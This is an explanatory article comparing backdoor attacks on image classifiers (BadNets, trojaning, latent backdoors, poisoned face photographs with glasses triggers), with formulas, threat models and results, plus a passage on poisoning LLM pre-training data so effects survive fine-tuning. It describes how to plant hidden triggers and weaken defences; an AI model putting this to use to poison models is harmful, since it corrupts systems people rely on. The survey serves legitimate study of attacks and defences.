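# What an attacker needs for digital and physical backdoor attacks on neural networks

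## What a backdoor attack is and three questions for comparing attacks

A backdoor attack makes a deep neural network (DNN) behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, an object or a condition of the scene. Some researchers call this a trojan. A DNN is a layered model whose numerical weights a computer learns from examples. The attacker usually tampers with the examples or the training process so that the network also learns a rule its owner did not intend. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the earliest demonstrations on DNNs to 2017. Most attacks since then have involved images, such as those of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces.

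These attacks differ widely in what they require of the attacker. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares seven attacks using three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the trigger arises in the physical world, where a camera can see it, rather than existing only as an edit to an image file. The second is whether the attacker must know the network, since some attacks require detailed knowledge of it and others require none. The third is whether the attacker must falsify the labels of training examples. Answering these questions for a given attack requires some understanding of how a classifier learns.

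### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image, in the form of a long list of pixel values, and returns one number for each possible class. The class with the highest number is the network's answer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, of which there may be millions. To set them, a developer collects $N$ training images $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$ and picks a loss function $L$, which measures how far the network's output lies from the label. Training is the search for the weights that make the total loss smallest:

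$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. Instead, the computer repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss and makes those changes. This procedure doesn't check why an image has its label, so the network tends to use any feature of the training images that predicts the label, whether that is the shape of a sign or a yellow square stuck to it.

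Afterwards, the developer measures the network's accuracy on validation images that were not used in training. This usual quality check does not detect a backdoor because the validation images do not contain the trigger.

### A worked example: BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts from the common practice of having someone else train a network. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a network that is already trained. In the paper's main scenario, a user sends the trainer a training set and a description of the network's layers, and the trainer returns the weights. The user tests the network on validation images that the trainer has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a threshold.

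The attacker here is the trainer. The user has fixed the network's layers in advance and would easily notice extra ones. Without that constraint, the attacker could build one network for the intended task and a second to detect the trigger, then add a final layer that switches between them. Gu and colleagues wanted to find out whether a single network with the prescribed layers could learn both tasks.

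They first tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy (a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels), gave the copies false labels, and trained the network on the enlarged set. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 combinations of true digit and false digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the images with the trigger did not get the attacker's label.

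A harder version of the attack required the network to answer with the *next* digit whenever the trigger was present, so it still had to read the digit correctly. The network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of these images. A network trained without the backdoor misreads 0.50% of clean images, so the extra task added almost no errors. Gu and colleagues found filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger.

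The second experiment involved a more dangerous mistake than misreading a digit. It used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each scaled to look about the size of a sticky note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto training images and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. "Speed limit" was the target class, the label the attacker wants the network to give inputs with the trigger.

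| Result (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues stress the first row, where average accuracy stays close to the honest network's, and the third, where more than nine in ten stop signs with a trigger are classified as speed-limit signs. The second row shows that with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by twelve points. A user who checked each class separately might well have rejected the network.

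They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network trained to respond to a yellow square labelled the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is the paper's best-known result, but it also has the least evidence, because it rests on one sign and includes no success rate for different distances, angles or lighting. The trigger was physical only when the attack was used, since during training it had been added digitally by editing image files.

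Gu and colleagues also tested transfer learning, in which a user takes a network trained for one task and retrains part of it for another. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The backdoor still caused mistakes but could no longer force a particular answer. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy with the trigger dropped as low as 30.8%, though accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%.

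Stickers can also fool a properly trained network. Researchers had already designed stickers for stop signs that work as adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often too small to notice, that cause a network to make mistakes. An attacker using this method has to find a pattern that exploits the network's existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness during training and can therefore choose the pattern, even one as ordinary as a sticky note.

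### The training objective with poisoned examples in it

In BadNets the trainer is malicious, but an honest trainer who unknowingly uses the same poisoned images would produce much the same network. Guo and colleagues make this visible by splitting the training objective in two. Let the clean examples be $(x_i, y_i)$, numbering $N_c$, and the poisoned ones $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$, numbering $N_p$, where each $\tilde{x}_j$ contains the trigger. Training on the mixture then means finding

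$$\theta_{\text{backdoor}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{N_c} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big) \right]$$

The loss function is the ordinary one. The first sum rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards the attacker's answer on images with the trigger. A trainer who does not know about the poison sees the two sums as one.

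Both parts can become small together because they rarely require different labels for the same image. A plain stop sign belongs under the first sum, a stop sign with a yellow square belongs under the second, and a network with enough weights can fit both. If ordinary images often contained the trigger and had correct labels, the two sums would pull the weights in opposite directions. To avoid this in the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in every original image. The balance also depends on the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. As Gu and colleagues raised it, the trigger worked more reliably, but the network misclassified more clean images.

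After training, the attacker does not need to change the network again. The backdoor is in the weights and takes effect when the network receives an input containing the trigger.

### Two measures of success

The two sums correspond to two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants both to be high, so that people keep using the network and the backdoor works reliably.

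Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, 200 of them speed-limit signs, and the target class is "speed limit". Without the trigger, the backdoored network labels 940 photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. A network of the same design with no backdoor labels 945 correctly, so the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point. To measure the attack, the tester sets aside the 200 speed-limit signs and adds the trigger to the other 800 photographs. If the network labels 760 of these "speed limit", the attack success rate is 760/800, or 95%.

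The tester sets the 200 photographs aside because "speed limit" is the correct answer for them. If they were left in, a network with no backdoor that read every sign perfectly would score 20%. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class in their definition. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole test distribution, so two papers can report different rates for the same behaviour. The difference is negligible when there are many classes, but not when there are only three.

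A success rate should also be compared with an honest network's results on images with the same trigger. In another of the traffic-sign tests, the yellow square lowered even the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy on the same kind of image was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of the drop and the square itself caused a little of it.

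### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change

Whether an attack works depends on the attacker's means. A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and means of interference. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for threat models. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats what an attacker knows and what an attacker can control as separate dimensions.

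An attacker may control some of the training data, the network's weights, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the inputs to the network once it is in use. An attacker may also be able to send queries and read the answers. The scheme also includes "label limit", a restriction that applies to attackers who can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. An attacker who poisons the training data gains nothing without a way to present the trigger to the finished system.

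On the side of knowledge there are three grades:

- A **white-box** attacker knows the system in full, including the network's weights.
- A **grey-box** attacker knows part of it, perhaps the arrangement of the layers without the weights, or the weights without the training data.
- A **black-box** attacker knows nothing beyond what the network's outputs reveal, and sometimes cannot see even those.

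An attacker without access to the victim's network can sometimes train a similar one, called a surrogate model, and use it to design the poisoned examples. These examples may also work on the victim's network.

An attacker's knowledge of a network is separate from their ability to change the network or its training data. Anyone who downloads a published network can read all of its weights, but they cannot plant a backdoor in the copy that a company runs on its own machines, because they cannot alter that copy. A stranger who leaves doctored photographs on the internet for a developer to collect may be able to plant a backdoor by changing the training data, even if they know nothing about the network.

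Guo and colleagues classify attacks only by how much control the attacker has. Under *full control*, the attacker trains the model and therefore knows how it is trained. Under *partial control*, someone else trains the model, and the attacker can only interfere with data collection and perhaps with the labels.

BadNets falls under full control, but it shows that a threat model can include more access than an attack needs. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to change any training setting and to write the weights by hand. For the digits and the US signs, they planted the backdoor by adding images with false labels, and in some of the digit runs they also adjusted the training settings. They edited weights directly only to strengthen the backdoor in the Swedish experiment. A weaker attacker, with access only to the data and its labels, might have achieved most of these results.

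### True and false labels

Labels need a separate question because people sometimes check them. In a dirty-label attack, also known as label poisoning, the attacker adds training examples with false labels, such as an image of a stop sign with a yellow square labeled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the labels still match what a person sees. The attacker instead alters images that already belong to the target class, for example by adding the yellow square to real speed-limit signs and leaving them labeled "speed limit".

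Guo and colleagues point out that a trainer who inspects the data can easily spot false labels, so dirty-label attacks under partial control usually presuppose a trainer who does not inspect it. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem, and they also suit cases in which the attacker has no say over the labels, such as when an outside service labels the files people submit. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. The speed-limit signs show why, since the network can already recognise them by their numbers and shape and has little need to use the square.

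### The 2020 comparison

Li and colleagues compare their own attack with six earlier ones. The first comes from *Neural Trojans*, in which Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered a vendor selling a trained network with a hidden function. Yao and colleagues (2019) built a backdoor meant to survive retraining by the victim, and Chen and colleagues (2017) poisoned a face recognition system with a hand-made pattern. The next three attacks do not change labels. Barni and colleagues (2019) overlaid a wave-shaped signal on the image, Turner and colleagues (2018) used adversarial changes and computer-generated images, and a different Liu and colleagues (2020) imitated reflections. Li and colleagues' own attack uses a flickering LED lamp, which leaves stripes in a photograph as the camera takes it.

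The answers stand here as Li and colleagues published them, though with the attacks down the side instead of across the top.

| Attack | Physically generated | Knowledge of DNN | Label poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | Yes |
| Barni and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No |
| Turner and colleagues, 2018 | No | Yes | No |
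| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No | No |

The reference list gives *Neural Trojans* for the first entry, but the text of the paper describes an attacker who finds a trigger by reverse-engineering the network. In *Neural Trojans*, by Liu and colleagues, the vendor instead trains the network on examples from outside the normal data, such as printed 4s among handwritten digits, and those examples themselves act as triggers.

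Li and colleagues do not define the three headings individually, so readers have to infer their meaning from the threat model that accompanies the table. "Physically generated" describes how the poisoned examples are made. A "yes" means that the trigger is physical and already in the image when the camera captures it, as when a victim registers a face under the lamp. A "no" means that the attacker manipulates the input in some other way, for example by adding computed noise, and then has to get it into the training data. The heading therefore covers both the origin of the trigger and the attacker's access to the database.

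"Knowledge of DNN" is whether the attacker needs to know the model or how its owner trains it. An attacker can query the model and still count as a "no". Li and colleagues' attacker, for example, may submit images and see the final decision, but not the probabilities. There is no intermediate value for a grey-box attacker. "Label poisoning", the simplest of the three questions, separates dirty-label attacks from clean-label ones.

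BadNets is not in the table, although Li and colleagues describe it in their text. Its labels are false, and its attacker knows the network because the attacker trains it. The answer to the first question differs between training and the final test, because the yellow square was edited into image files during training but was a piece of paper on a real sign in the final test.

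## Trojaning and latent backdoors, whose triggers are computed from the network

The first two attacks in the 2020 comparison both use a digital trigger and false labels, and both require the attacker to know the network. The attacker obtains a copy of a network that someone else has already trained, changes its weights and passes the altered copy on. The trigger is computed from the network's own weights, whereas in BadNets the attacker could choose almost any pattern, even a picture of a flower.

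The attack that Li and colleagues describe under the first entry comes from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), not from *Neural Trojans*. Liu, Ma and colleagues carried it out on five networks: one each for recognising faces, spoken numbers, people's ages and the attitude of a sentence, and one for steering a simulated car.

### Changing a finished network without its training data

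Developers often publish a trained network but keep the training data private, sometimes for copyright reasons. This rules out the BadNets method, in which the attacker mixes poisoned images with the original ones. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can read every weight of a published network but has none of its training data. In their example, a company offers a driving network for download. The attacker alters and republishes it, and the new copy drives normally until a special sign appears at the roadside.

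The attacker begins with the trigger. Its position and outline are a free choice (Liu and colleagues used a square, a watermark and the Apple logo), but the colours inside the outline are left open. The attacker picks a neuron in one of the network's inner layers and searches for the colours that make it respond most strongly. Let $\Delta$ stand for the colours, $h(\Delta)$ for the neuron's response to an image that is blank apart from them, and $t$ for a high target value. The computer looks for

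$$\Delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Delta} \big(t - h(\Delta)\big)^2$$

The search for a trigger adjusts the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights using fixed images. In the face network, the search raised one neuron's response from 0 to 107.

Some neurons hardly react to anything in the trigger's part of the image, so Liu and colleagues chose one with strong connections to the layer before it. The finished backdoor worked on 91.6% of the original faces with the trigger. When they picked a neuron at random instead, its response stayed at 0 and the backdoor worked on only 47.4% of those faces.

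Next the attacker needs images for retraining. For each person the network can recognize, the attacker starts with an average face made from an unrelated public collection and adjusts its pixels until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person.

These odd images can replace the originals because the published weights already contain what the network learned from the real photographs. The attacker only has to preserve the network's existing answers while adding a new one, and images that the network already assigns to the right person with high confidence are enough for that.

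The attacker retrains the network on two copies of each reconstructed image, a plain one with its own person's label and one with the trigger and the target person's label. These copies correspond to the two sums of the poisoned training objective, with reconstructed images in place of real ones. The attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. This strengthens the path from that neuron to the target's label and weakens other paths to it, so that the network does not also assign that label to ordinary faces.

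Liu and colleagues first tried several simpler designs, whose failures help explain the final one. In the first, they left out the reconstructed images and retrained the face network on public photographs with the trigger. The backdoor then worked on 99% of those photographs but on only 36% of faces from the network's original training set with the trigger added. This retraining changed the weights only slightly, too little to override the network's strong predictions for people it had been trained on.

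They also tried an arbitrary logo as the trigger. A logo tends to affect many neurons a little and none strongly, so the attacker has to enlarge many weights, which disturbs the network's normal behaviour. In one attempt, even with part of the real training data, the network reached only 65% accuracy on clean faces and 64% on faces with the logo. Arbitrary patterns worked well in BadNets, but there the attacker had all the training data and could train the whole network.

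### Results of the trojaning attack

Liu and colleagues tested each altered network on the dataset that came with it and, for four of the five, on similar material from elsewhere. The accuracies before the attack are sums of two figures they print, the accuracy afterwards and the drop. (Their text describes the printed accuracy as that of the unaltered network, but their more detailed tables show that it belongs to the altered one.)

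| Task | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Success on original data (%) | Success on outside data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Speech recognition | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Age recognition | 55.8 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The fifth network steers a car in a simulator, and its trigger is a picture on a roadside billboard. Liu and colleagues retrained the network to turn slightly right when the billboard came into view. Without the billboard, its steering error was 0.018, the same as before the attack. With the billboard in view, the error rose to 0.393 and the car left the track.

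For faces, the trigger had to be fairly conspicuous. An opaque trigger worked on 98.8% of the original faces, while one with 70% transparency worked on 36.2%. (The main results list a 95.5% success rate for the face trigger at 70% transparency. This is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% figure, and they may mean 70% opacity.) Smaller triggers were also less effective. A trigger covering 10% of the image worked every time without lowering clean accuracy, but one covering 4% worked on 71.5% of the original faces and lowered clean accuracy by almost 23 points.

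Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. Reconstructing the images for the face network took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, which contradicts their claim that the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex network. The reconstruction was still short compared with the weeks or months of the original training.

An altered network can score higher than the original. Liu and colleagues added a public image collection to the data used to retrain a well-known object recognition network, then tested the network on the same collection. Its score rose by 2.7 points to 71.0%, and the trigger worked on 99% of the images. They acknowledge that the gain is overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted to those images and might be no better on new ones, but a user who compared published scores would not know this.

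Liu and colleagues tested two defences that other researchers had proposed against adversarial examples. The first reduces the number of colours in the input image. At its most severe setting, clean accuracy fell from 71.75% to 30.4%, while the trigger's success rate on the original faces rose from 83.65% to 96.65%. The second defence smooths the image. At its strongest setting, it cut the trigger's success rate from 86.2% to 52.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, from about 69% to 60%. Part of that drop occurred because Liu and colleagues, as part of the attack, had retrained the network to do badly on smoothed images so that users would be reluctant to smooth them.

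"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" suggests examining the distribution of a network's wrong answers as a possible way to detect the attack. The original face network's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the people it was trained to recognize, whereas the altered network's mistakes were concentrated on the target. The paper leaves the development of this method to later work.

The backdoor worked less well when the network's task changed. Liu and colleagues took the altered age network and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. It classified 76.2% of clean faces correctly, but only 56.0% of faces with the trigger. A network retrained from the unaltered original scored 76.7% on clean faces and 74.8% on faces with the trigger, so the backdoor still caused many errors. But the attacker could no longer choose the answer, because the retrained network no longer had age groups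 as outputs. Gu and colleagues had found much the same when they retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs.

### A backdoor for a class the network does not have yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) set out to overcome this loss of control in *Regula Sub-rosa*, whose conference version is titled *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They call the pretrained network the teacher and the customer's version the student. The customer copies every layer of the teacher except the last, adds a new last layer for the customer's own classes, and trains on a small set of local images. The earlier layers are usually frozen, so their weights do not change during this training. Tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer.

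An ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to a label in the last layer, which the customer throws away. The attacker's target may also not be among the teacher's classes. In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, Yao (2020) writes that transfer learning completely disrupts ordinary triggers. The results on Swedish signs and on gender suggest a weaker effect, since in both cases the trigger still caused mistakes after retraining.

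Yao and colleagues attach the trigger to an internal representation instead of a label. A representation is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Photographs of the same person produce similar lists in the later layers, and the last layer uses this similarity to identify the person. The attacker alters the teacher so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same list as a photograph of the target.

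Their running example is a face network that does not know Elon Musk. The attacker collects some photographs of Musk and some of other people, temporarily gives the network a last layer that includes Musk, and retrains it on both sets. The attacker then calculates a trigger that moves the representation of any face towards Musk's. Finally, the attacker adjusts the network's weights to bring the two even closer. If $f^{k}_\theta(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $k$ produces for image $x$, and $x_\Delta$ is the same image with the trigger, the adjustment reduces

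$$J(\theta) = L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f^{k}_\theta(x_\Delta),\, \varphi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, calculated with the image's true label $y$. In the second, $\varphi$ is the average representation of the target's photographs, $D$ measures the distance between $\varphi$ and the representation of the image with the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this distance. After the adjustment, the attacker replaces the temporary layer with the original one. The teacher again has only its advertised classes, so no test of those classes can show that the trigger gives an image a representation close to Musk's.

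Suppose a company downloads this teacher to build a recognition system for its staff, including Musk. The frozen layers turn Musk's photographs into similar lists, and the company trains the new last layer to label such lists "Musk". A stranger's face with the trigger produces almost the same list, so it receives the same label. The company has therefore completed the backdoor using unaltered photographs and correct labels. The attack would work equally well if the company had named the class "Tesla Founder".

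Yao and colleagues prove this as a lemma, but the proof depends on two conditions. The customer must leave every layer up to layer $k$ frozen, and the two representations must be close enough for the later layers to treat them alike. The attacker can encourage the first by recommending which layers to freeze, as publishers of pretrained networks normally do. Whether the representations are close enough has to be tested by experiment.

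### Results of the latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues tried the attack on four pairs of tasks. They adapted a teacher for the digits 0 to 4 into a student for 5 to 9, a teacher for German traffic signs into a student for US signs, and a face network into one student for recognising 65 new people and another for recognising irises. The trigger was always a square in the bottom right corner, covering 4% of the image. In the main test the attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target, none of them in the student's training set. In a harder test the attacker had only one image of the target.

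| Student's task | Clean accuracy, honest teacher (%) | Clean accuracy, altered teacher (%) | Success with several target images (%) | Average success with one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.0 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 46.6 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 85.6 | 100 | 70.1 |
| Faces | 97.4 | 91.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Irises | 90.4 | 90.8 | 100 | 78.6 |

Yao and colleagues call the clean accuracies comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks, but the face student's accuracy fell by 5.6 points. A customer who had also tried a teacher without the backdoor might have noticed. The success rates were mostly measured on images outside the student's own classes, such as German signs shown to a student that classifies US signs, though Yao and colleagues report the same success on the student's own test images.

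The calculated trigger was essential here too. On traffic signs, 100 randomly generated patterns all had success rates below 20%. For faces, the attacker needed only four images of each person who was not the target to reach a success rate of 100%.

Another three tests used images of the target from a different source than the student's training data. For the US stop sign, the attacker used smartphone photographs taken in the street (the paper gives their number as 10 in one place and 16 in another), and the attack succeeded every time. For irises, the student's training data came from eight volunteers who photographed their own eyes, while the attacker cropped the target's eyes from headshots found online. This attack succeeded 90.8% of the time.

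In the last of these tests, Yao and colleagues imagined an attacker who wants to deceive a future White House face recognition system but does not know who the next president will be. With one politician as the target, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. An attacker can also plant backdoors for several candidates in the same teacher model, each with its own trigger. The success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three candidates but was 60% for nine.

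### Which layers the customer retrains

Yao and colleagues tested four defences on the face task. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that would make the network assign every image to a given class, and treats such a change as a likely trigger. It cannot check the teacher for this backdoor because the teacher lacks the target class. Applied to the student, it reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least to classification and then retrains the network on clean data. The attack's success rate began to fall only after a quarter of the neurons had been removed, and by the end the student's clean accuracy was below 11.5%. Blurring the input images weakened the trigger, but enough blurring to bring the success rate below 20% also brought clean accuracy below 65%.

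The fourth defence, retraining more layers than the teacher's publisher recommends, worked. The attacker had placed the backdoor at layer 14 of 16. When the customer's training also changed any earlier layer, the attack's success rate dropped to 0%.

Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on the customer's choices. A customer with plenty of data could retrain every layer, but people use transfer learning because they lack that data, and retraining many layers on a few images causes overfitting. In the experiment, clean accuracy fell as more layers were retrained. Yao and colleagues suggest that the customer estimate the earliest layer an attacker could have used and retrain from there. In their tests, moving the backdoor to earlier layers made it much less effective, because the representations there are very large and the calculation often failed to converge. They expect that an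 attacker with more data and computing power might make an earlier-layer backdoor work.

The effects of poisoning a language model can also persist through fine-tuning, even when the attacker knows much less. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, then fine-tuned them into chat assistants. With 0.1% of the original training data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The simplest attack, which makes the model produce gibberish, persisted with only 0.001% poisoned. One likely reason is that a chat assistant keeps the vocabulary of the model it came from, so fine-tuning does not discard the output that the attacker tied to the trigger, whereas the student image models of 2019 all received a new last layer. Poisoning might also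 persist in robot control models, which developers often build on pretrained networks too.

### Photographed signs and digital triggers

Yao and colleagues describe three of their tests as real-world attacks, and two of these used smartphone photographs. The entry under "Physically generated" is "No" because the trigger was a square of calculated pixels set into an image file. The photographs showed the attacker what the target looked like or were used as the student's training data. Yao and colleagues mention a small sticker on a speed-limit sign as a possible use of the attack, but they report no test with a photographed trigger.

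Liu and colleagues' billboard comes closer to a physical trigger because it stands in the scene and looks larger as the car approaches. But the scene is simulated, so the test involved no printing, weather or camera. In their other tests, they added the trigger to a file or, for sentences, to the text.

The "No" is therefore correct for both attacks, but it reflects only what the researchers tested, not whether a printed copy of either trigger would work. A printed copy might not work, because both triggers became weaker when the researchers smoothed or blurred the image, and a slightly out-of-focus camera has a similar effect.

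### Whose network and whose labels

The "Yes" under "Knowledge of DNN" is also correct, but these attackers need more than knowledge. They must read the weights, change them, and persuade someone to use the altered network. The 2020 comparison has no heading for this kind of control. An attacker who tampers with the training code instead of the finished weights would also be hard to place in it.

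These attackers also need less knowledge than Li and colleagues suggest when they write that such attacks assume full knowledge of the model and how its owner trains it. The trojaning attacker has every weight but no training data. The latent attacker knows the teacher completely but never sees the student's data or final layers, and has to guess which classes the victim will add. In NIST's terms, this attacker has white-box access to the teacher but only grey-box access to the student, which is the network the victim finally uses.

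In both attacks, all the poisoned examples stay on the attacker's computer, and the victim receives only weights. Li and colleagues write that both attacks assume a way to get poisoned examples into the training database, which is wrong if they mean the victim's database.

This changes what the "Yes" under "Label poisoning" means. The trojaning attacker uses false labels, because half of the retraining images carry the trigger and are labeled with the target's name. But the attacker makes these labels for private use, and no customer ever sees them. This dirty-label attack therefore already has the usual advantage of a clean-label attack, which is that it survives an inspection of the training data.

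For the latent backdoor, the "Yes" is doubtful even in that limited sense. The loss that Yao and colleagues minimise uses only true labels, and it gives the images with the trigger no label, only a representation to match. If label poisoning means a false label on a training example, the answer for Yao and colleagues should be "No". One could argue that pushing the representation of a stranger's face towards Musk's is a false label in another form, but Li and colleagues do not make that argument, and their description of the attack mentions only matching features.

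## Poisoned face photographs and a pair of glasses, with no knowledge of the network

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who can only add a small number of labelled images to the training set before someone else trains the network on it. The attacker cannot read, alter or pass on the network's weights, as the trojaning and latent attackers needed to. The attacker also doesn't know how the network's layers are arranged and has none of the victim's training images.

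In one example, a company replaces staff badges with face recognition. An insider on the team that collects the photographs adds a few dozen images under the name of a colleague who has access to most rooms. The company then trains the network as usual. Anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses at the door can then pass for that colleague.

Chen and colleagues describe this as the weakest set of assumptions in poisoning research. That is true of the assumptions about what the attacker knows, but the attacker still needs a way to add photographs to the training database.

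### Four ways to make a poisoned image

All four methods label every poisoned image with the target person's name, regardless of who it shows. They differ in the trigger.

The first method uses a single photograph as the trigger, such as one of the attacker. The attacker makes a few copies and randomly changes each pixel value by at most 5, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The copies look the same to a person, and the noise simulates differences between cameras. The backdoor works only for images very close to that photograph.

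The other methods use a pattern that the attacker can add to any face. In the blended method, the attacker mixes the pattern $k$ into the face image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha\, k + (1-\alpha)\, x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel on a cheek has the value 180 and the pattern has the value 30 there. With a ratio of 0.2, the new value is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 180 = 150, which is noticeably darker. With a ratio of 0.02, it is 177, a difference few people would see.

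Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image made of random pixels. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon shows up like a watermark, while the random pixels are still hard to notice. The attacker can also use a low ratio to hide the pattern in the training set, where someone might look at the images, and a higher ratio when using the backdoor, to make it more reliable.

Blending changes the whole image, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do. The accessory method therefore pastes a picture of glasses onto the face and leaves all other pixels unchanged. The fourth method, the blended accessory, combines the two by making the glasses faint in the training images, with a ratio of 0.2, and solid in use. If a dark frame with the value 30 covered the cheek pixel, the pixel would be 150 in the training image and 30 at the door.

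### How many images the attacker needed

Chen and colleagues used the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, a set of faces cropped from video frames. After they removed people with fewer than 100 images, it held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network, from scratch. When trained without poisoned images, it identified 97.83% of the test faces correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 0.85, since a security system would normally reject a less certain match.

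| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 | 100 |
| Cartoon, ratio 0.02 in training and 0.2 in use | 115 | 83.0 |
| Cartoon, same ratios | 577 | 99.9 |
| Random pixels, ratio 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use | 115 | 97.4 |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size, solid | 57 | over 90 |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size, faint in training | 57 | over 90 |
| Black-framed glasses, large, faint in training | 57 | 7.3 |
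| Black-framed glasses, medium size, faint in training | 115 | 22.1 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. In the worst case, with 1,154 images containing the cartoon, it fell to 95.6%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the wrong pattern or glasses never triggered the backdoor.

The five-image result is the most striking, but it is narrow. Chen and colleagues tested each of ten backdoors on the original photograph and on 20 fresh copies with random noise. They did not test whether a new photograph of the same person would work, as an attacker at a door would need it to.

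The black-framed glasses did badly at first, probably because they cover less of the face than the sunglasses. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses exceeded 90%. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also lists trigger size, the share of poisoned data and model complexity among the factors that decide whether a model learns a backdoor.

The 57 poisoned images make up about 0.01% of the whole training set, which is the poisoning rate. The average person in the dataset has around 470 images, so adding 57 would make roughly a tenth of that person's class poisoned. The share within the class matters because the training procedure drew the same number of images for every person in each pass through the data. A target with few genuine photographs would therefore probably be easier to attack than one with thousands.

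### Why false labels make knowledge of the network unnecessary

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses the trigger before the network is trained. The victim then trains the network on data that includes the attacker's falsely labeled examples, which teach it to respond to the trigger. The trojaning attacker instead designs a trigger for a network that has already been trained.

For a single image, the usual loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. If $s$ is the score from which the network calculates that probability, then

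$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = 1 - p$$

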